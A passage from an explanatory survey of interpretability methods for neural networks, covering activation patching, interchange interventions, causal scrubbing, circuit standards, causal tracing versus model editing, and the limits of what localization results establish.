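The drops in the smaller model are weak evidence that the new heads support reasoning, though Park and colleagues interpret them that way. AIME has 30 problems a year, so the fall from 30.0% to 26.6% is one problem, and the rise from 40.0% to 53.3% in the larger model is four. Zeroing the TriviaQA heads did far more damage to the smaller model, probably because it broke text generation. The search compared the openings of answers, so some of the new heads may control style.

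The result can also depend on how many attempts the model gets. In Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off, zeroing heads found only in that mode raised AIME 2024 accuracy from 30.0% to 36.6%. With up to 64 attempts per problem, the intact model solved slightly more.

### When a fixed text is enough

A fixed text is better for finding which components or earlier sentences a particular prediction depends on. The model reads the same words in every run, so a difference at token 200 can't come from a change of wording at token 3. But the patched model might never write that text itself, so claims about accuracy, the length of the reasoning or recovery from mistakes have to be tested by letting it generate freely.

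The same choice arises in robot control. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) patched two models that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. They sampled 10,000 steps from recorded demonstrations, altered the instruction, and measured how closely the predicted action matched the recording. Reversing a direction, such as "left" to "right", had some of the largest effects, so the instruction influences the action. But the actions of a robot that correctly obeyed the new instruction would also have differed from the recording. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest letting the robot act on its own predictions, or comparing its movement with the one specified by the altered instruction.

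## What a localization result establishes about the mechanism

A patching experiment shows that replacing the activation at some site changed the output. Researchers often also say that the site represents, computes or stores something, each of which is a different claim. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues list such mismatches between what researchers measure and what they claim among the field's main sources of error. The table orders the claims roughly by strength.

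| Claim about a site | Evidence needed beyond the patch itself |
|---|---|
| It affects the output on these prompts | An interval, held-out prompts and a second type of replacement value |
| It carries a named variable | Swaps that change only this variable and give the answers it predicts, including on new names and templates |
| It computes that variable | Signs that its inputs contain the ingredients but not yet the variable, and that changing the ingredients changes its output as predicted |
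| Its weights store the ability | Moving the weights into a model that lacks the ability, on the same input |
| Changing it will control the behaviour | Making the change, comparing it with the same change elsewhere, and checking paraphrases and unrelated prompts |

For example, the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit carry the position of the repeated name, but they read it from earlier heads rather than computing it. The order is not strict, because a researcher can sometimes control a behaviour from a site that contributed little to it.

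### Interchange interventions against a causal model

To test whether a site carries a named variable, the experimenter first writes the hypothesis as a small algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses an algorithm with four binary inputs. It checks whether the first two inputs match (B₁) and whether the last two match (B₂), then outputs 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal.

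In a simplified version of their network, the first layer computes H₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and H₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), and treats x₃ and x₄ the same way. H₁ and H₂ are both 0 exactly when the first two inputs match, so the hypothesis is that this pair of units carries B₁. One test goes as follows:

1. Run the network on (1, 1, 0, 1). Here B₁ is 1 and B₂ is 0, so the answer is 0.
2. Run it on (0, 1, 0, 0). Here B₁ is 0 and B₂ is 1, so the answer is again 0.
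3. In the algorithm, give the first input the B₁ of the second. B₁ and B₂ are now both 0, so the predicted answer is 1.
4. In the network, copy H₁ and H₂ from the second run into the first, and check that the output is 1.

Neither original run gave the answer 1, so a patch that only carried over the second run's answer would not produce it. Copying H₁ alone also fails, because H₁ is 0 in both runs.

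If the network agrees with the algorithm on all such swaps, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network, meaning a simpler model that correctly predicts the effects of interventions as well as ordinary outputs. In practice, researchers test a sample of swaps and report interchange intervention accuracy.

### Causal scrubbing

In an interchange intervention, researchers change a variable and predict a new answer. In causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, they instead keep the variable the same, change everything else, and predict that the model will perform as before.

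The experimenter states a hypothesis about which components matter and what each one computes. Working backwards from the output, they replace each important component's activation with its activation on another prompt where the variable it supposedly computes has the same value, then do the same for that component's inputs. They replace the activations of supposedly irrelevant components with activations from random prompts. The score is the share of the model's performance that remains.

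Suppose the hypothesis is that the S-inhibition heads pass on only the position of the repeated name. The experimenter may then replace the heads' output on "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with their output on a sentence about Alice and Bob that repeats "Bob", because the second name is the repeated one in both sentences. These heads also carry the name's identity, so performance should fall somewhat, which would show that the hypothesis is incomplete. An interchange test on position could miss this if position alone were enough to change the answer.

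A more detailed hypothesis passes the test more easily because it treats fewer prompts as equivalent. At the extreme, a hypothesis that every detail of the prompt matters to every component permits no swaps and always scores 100%. Readers therefore can't tell much from a score unless they know how much the hypothesis allowed the experimenter to change.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

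The IOI study set three standards for a circuit C in a model M. Let F(S) be the average logit difference after ablating everything outside the set S, and let C∖K be C without the components in K.

- *Faithfulness*: F(C) is close to F(M).
- *Completeness*: F(C∖K) is close to F(M∖K) for every subset K of the circuit.
- *Minimality*: for every component v in the circuit, there is some K for which removing v from C∖K changes F substantially.

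Suppose heads a and b can each supply the answer, so that F is 1 if either is present and 0 otherwise. The circuit {a} is perfectly faithful, but it is incomplete, because removing K = {a} drops its score to 0 while the model still scores 1. The circuit {a, b} is complete. It is also minimal, because removing either head changes the score once the other is gone. If minimality considered only single removals from the intact circuit, both heads would appear unnecessary.

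Nobody can check every subset of a large circuit, so researchers test random subsets or search for bad ones. A circuit that meets all three standards contains the right parts, but the standards do not test any description of what those parts do.

### Where an ability comes from

A component can be decisive in a patching experiment because it combines or amplifies a signal that other components produced. *Weight Patching* tries to distinguish such components from those that produce the signal by comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version on the same input. The experimenters copy the weights of one head or neuron from the tuned model into the base model and measure how much this moves the base model's residual stream towards a direction associated with following the instruction. For comparison, they also copy the component's activation instead of its weights.

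For an instruction to write in capital letters, copying activations in Llama-3.2-3B mostly singled out attention heads in the middle layers, while copying weights pointed more to neurons in early layers. Ablating a few of the heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring them in the base model recovered little, as one would expect if the heads route a signal that the base model doesn't produce. The early neurons had large effects in both tests.

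The method locates only what differs between two models. It can suggest which weights instruction tuning changed to make the model obey, but not which weights let it write capital letters, since the base model may already have that ability. The method also depends on the chosen direction, and the researchers found a reliable direction for only some of the instructions in their benchmark.

### Causal tracing and the best layer to edit

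If causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact, that location should be a good place to change the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (*Does Localization Inform Editing?*, 2023) tested this with 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. They used ROME, an editing method that Meng and colleagues introduced alongside causal tracing. ROME changes one weight matrix in one MLP block so that the model gives a chosen false answer.

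For each fact, they edited each of nine layers in turn and calculated

rewrite score = (new probability of the false answer − old probability) / (1 − old probability)

The tracing effect at a layer was the largest share of the lost probability that restoring MLP outputs there could recover, using windows of five layers. At layer 6, ROME's default in this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13. In most layers it was close to zero. Across all layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

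ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict, and much of the 94.7% probably reflects the failure at the last layer. But this is not enough to defend the original assumption, because Hase and colleagues got the same result with scores for paraphrases and for unwanted changes to similar subjects, with three other editing methods, and in GPT-2 XL.

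"Does Localization Inform Editing?" also tested editing tasks that were more like tracing. In the closest version, the edit had to make the model give the true answer despite noise in the subject's embeddings. Even then, the tracing results explained only about 3% of the variance in editing success beyond what the choice of layer explained.

Hase and colleagues suggest that information about a fact builds up over many layers, and that an edit at one layer can override what others contribute. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." On this view, tracing shows where the information is during a run, which is a different question from where changing the weights would work best. They leave open why editing works at so many layers when later layers normally need the right input from earlier ones.

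### Fine-tuning the components that patching finds

*Specialist Mediators* (Asiaee, 2026) found a similar gap after fine-tuning Pythia-410M on three sets of questions. It patched activations from each fine-tuned model into the base model on the same input and measured how much of the gain in the reference answer's log-probability this recovered. Of 408 heads and MLP blocks, the five highest-ranked recovered 93% of the gain on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), 103% on PubMedQA (biomedical questions) and 34% on GSM8K (school mathematics).

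Much of what the model learned was when to stop, since the token that ends the answer accounted for 89% of the gain on MMLU and at least 60% on PubMedQA. Its accuracy on MMLU remained at chance. The high figures therefore do not show that five components hold the new knowledge.

Asiaee then trained small sets of additional weights, called *adapters*, in selected layers of the base model. He compared layers chosen from the patching results with randomly chosen layers, keeping the number of trained weights equal. The table gives the average loss, where lower is better.

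| Layers trained | GSM8K | MMLU | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by patching | 1.310 | 0.727 | 1.178 |
| Random | 1.278 | 0.730 | 1.192 |
| All, with smaller adapters | 1.227 | 0.727 | 1.296 |

Choosing layers by patching gave no advantage over random layers on GSM8K, and its small advantages on the other two tasks were within the variation between training runs. The comparison may understate patching's value, because Asiaee chose layers by their attention heads even though MLP blocks were among the highest-ranked components. But a patch inserts finished activations, whereas an adapter has to learn to produce them, so patching may succeed at a layer where an adapter fails.

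### Alignment maps that can fit any algorithm

The result of an interchange test also depends on how the experimenter looks for the variable. Distributed alignment search rotates the activations into new coordinates, swaps some of these, and rotates back. The definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible function, called an *alignment map*, in place of the rotation.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that every layer can produce every output. Each activation vector then identifies its input, so a flexible enough map can compute the algorithm's output after a swap and choose activations that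 make the network produce it. In that case, the map performs the computation that the experimenter attributes to the network.

Sutter and colleagues also tested an IOI algorithm with one internal variable, the order of the names, on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a nonlinear map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% in randomly initialized models of every size, even though these models cannot do the task.

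Two results from Sutter and colleagues suggest a way to guard against these false positives. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only after training, roughly as the model's own ability improved. The nonlinear map failed when the test sentences used names absent from its training data. Testing on new names and on random networks would therefore have exposed the false positives. However, Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify preferring linear maps, and some networks do encode information nonlinearly.

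Restricting the search to linear maps doesn't guarantee that it finds the hypothesized variable either, as the subspace illusion suggests. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps can combine causally unrelated features to imitate that variable. With a map more expressive than a rotation, a subject's gender could control whether the verb was singular or plural. Such a result shows that the search found something other than a genuine feature for number, but the model may still have one.

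### Many explanations of one network

Even without flexible maps, the usual criteria can accept many explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, and they found 85 that gave the right answer on every input with the rest of the network deleted. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates. They also tested two algorithms and found that both could be matched to the neurons with perfect interchange accuracy, in 159 ways in total.

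As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced that number, perhaps because it left fewer spare neurons.

These counts partly reflect lenient standards. A circuit had to work alone but did not have to be complete, so one half of a redundant pair would count. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss because they passed the interchange test. Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would help, because simplicity did not single out one explanation either. A more promising approach is to run an intervention for which two explanations predict different results. Nobody has shown how common the problem is in language models, where checking every circuit is impossible.

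### Causes that patching misses

The opposite error is to miss a real cause, which can happen when several components are each sufficient and the experimenter noises them one at a time. Mueller notes that causes can also be missed because causal dependence is not always transitive. For example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. Surviving depends on ducking, and ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, a component may affect an intermediate variable without measurably affecting the final answer.

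An earlier circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M contained a layer 3 feature that promotes the next item, but nothing leading into that feature. Mueller repeated the search, measuring that feature's activation instead of the logit difference. This revealed a chain from features for particular numbers, through features for lists of numbers, to features for increasing sequences. It also brought in features of doubtful relevance, such as one for numbers in citations. Measuring intermediate variables helps explain how a site computes something, but it also produces a larger circuit that is harder to interpret.

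### What a limited claim is good for

One reply to these objections is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic standard that judges explanations by whether they help people predict or control the system. By that standard, causal tracing gave useful guidance about position, if not about layers. It pointed to the last token of the subject, and ROME works better on average when it targets that token rather than others.

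*Weight Patching* merged versions of Llama 2 13B specialized in code, mathematics and following instructions. For each head and neuron, it gave more weight to the version in which that component had a higher localization score. For three of the four combinations, this merge had the highest average across six benchmarks of the methods compared. For code and instructions, it averaged 37.8, compared with 34.5 for the best alternative. The exception was code and mathematics, where it averaged 33.2 and the best alternative averaged 33.7. Repeating the merge with the scores shuffled among components would show how much of the gain came from the localization.
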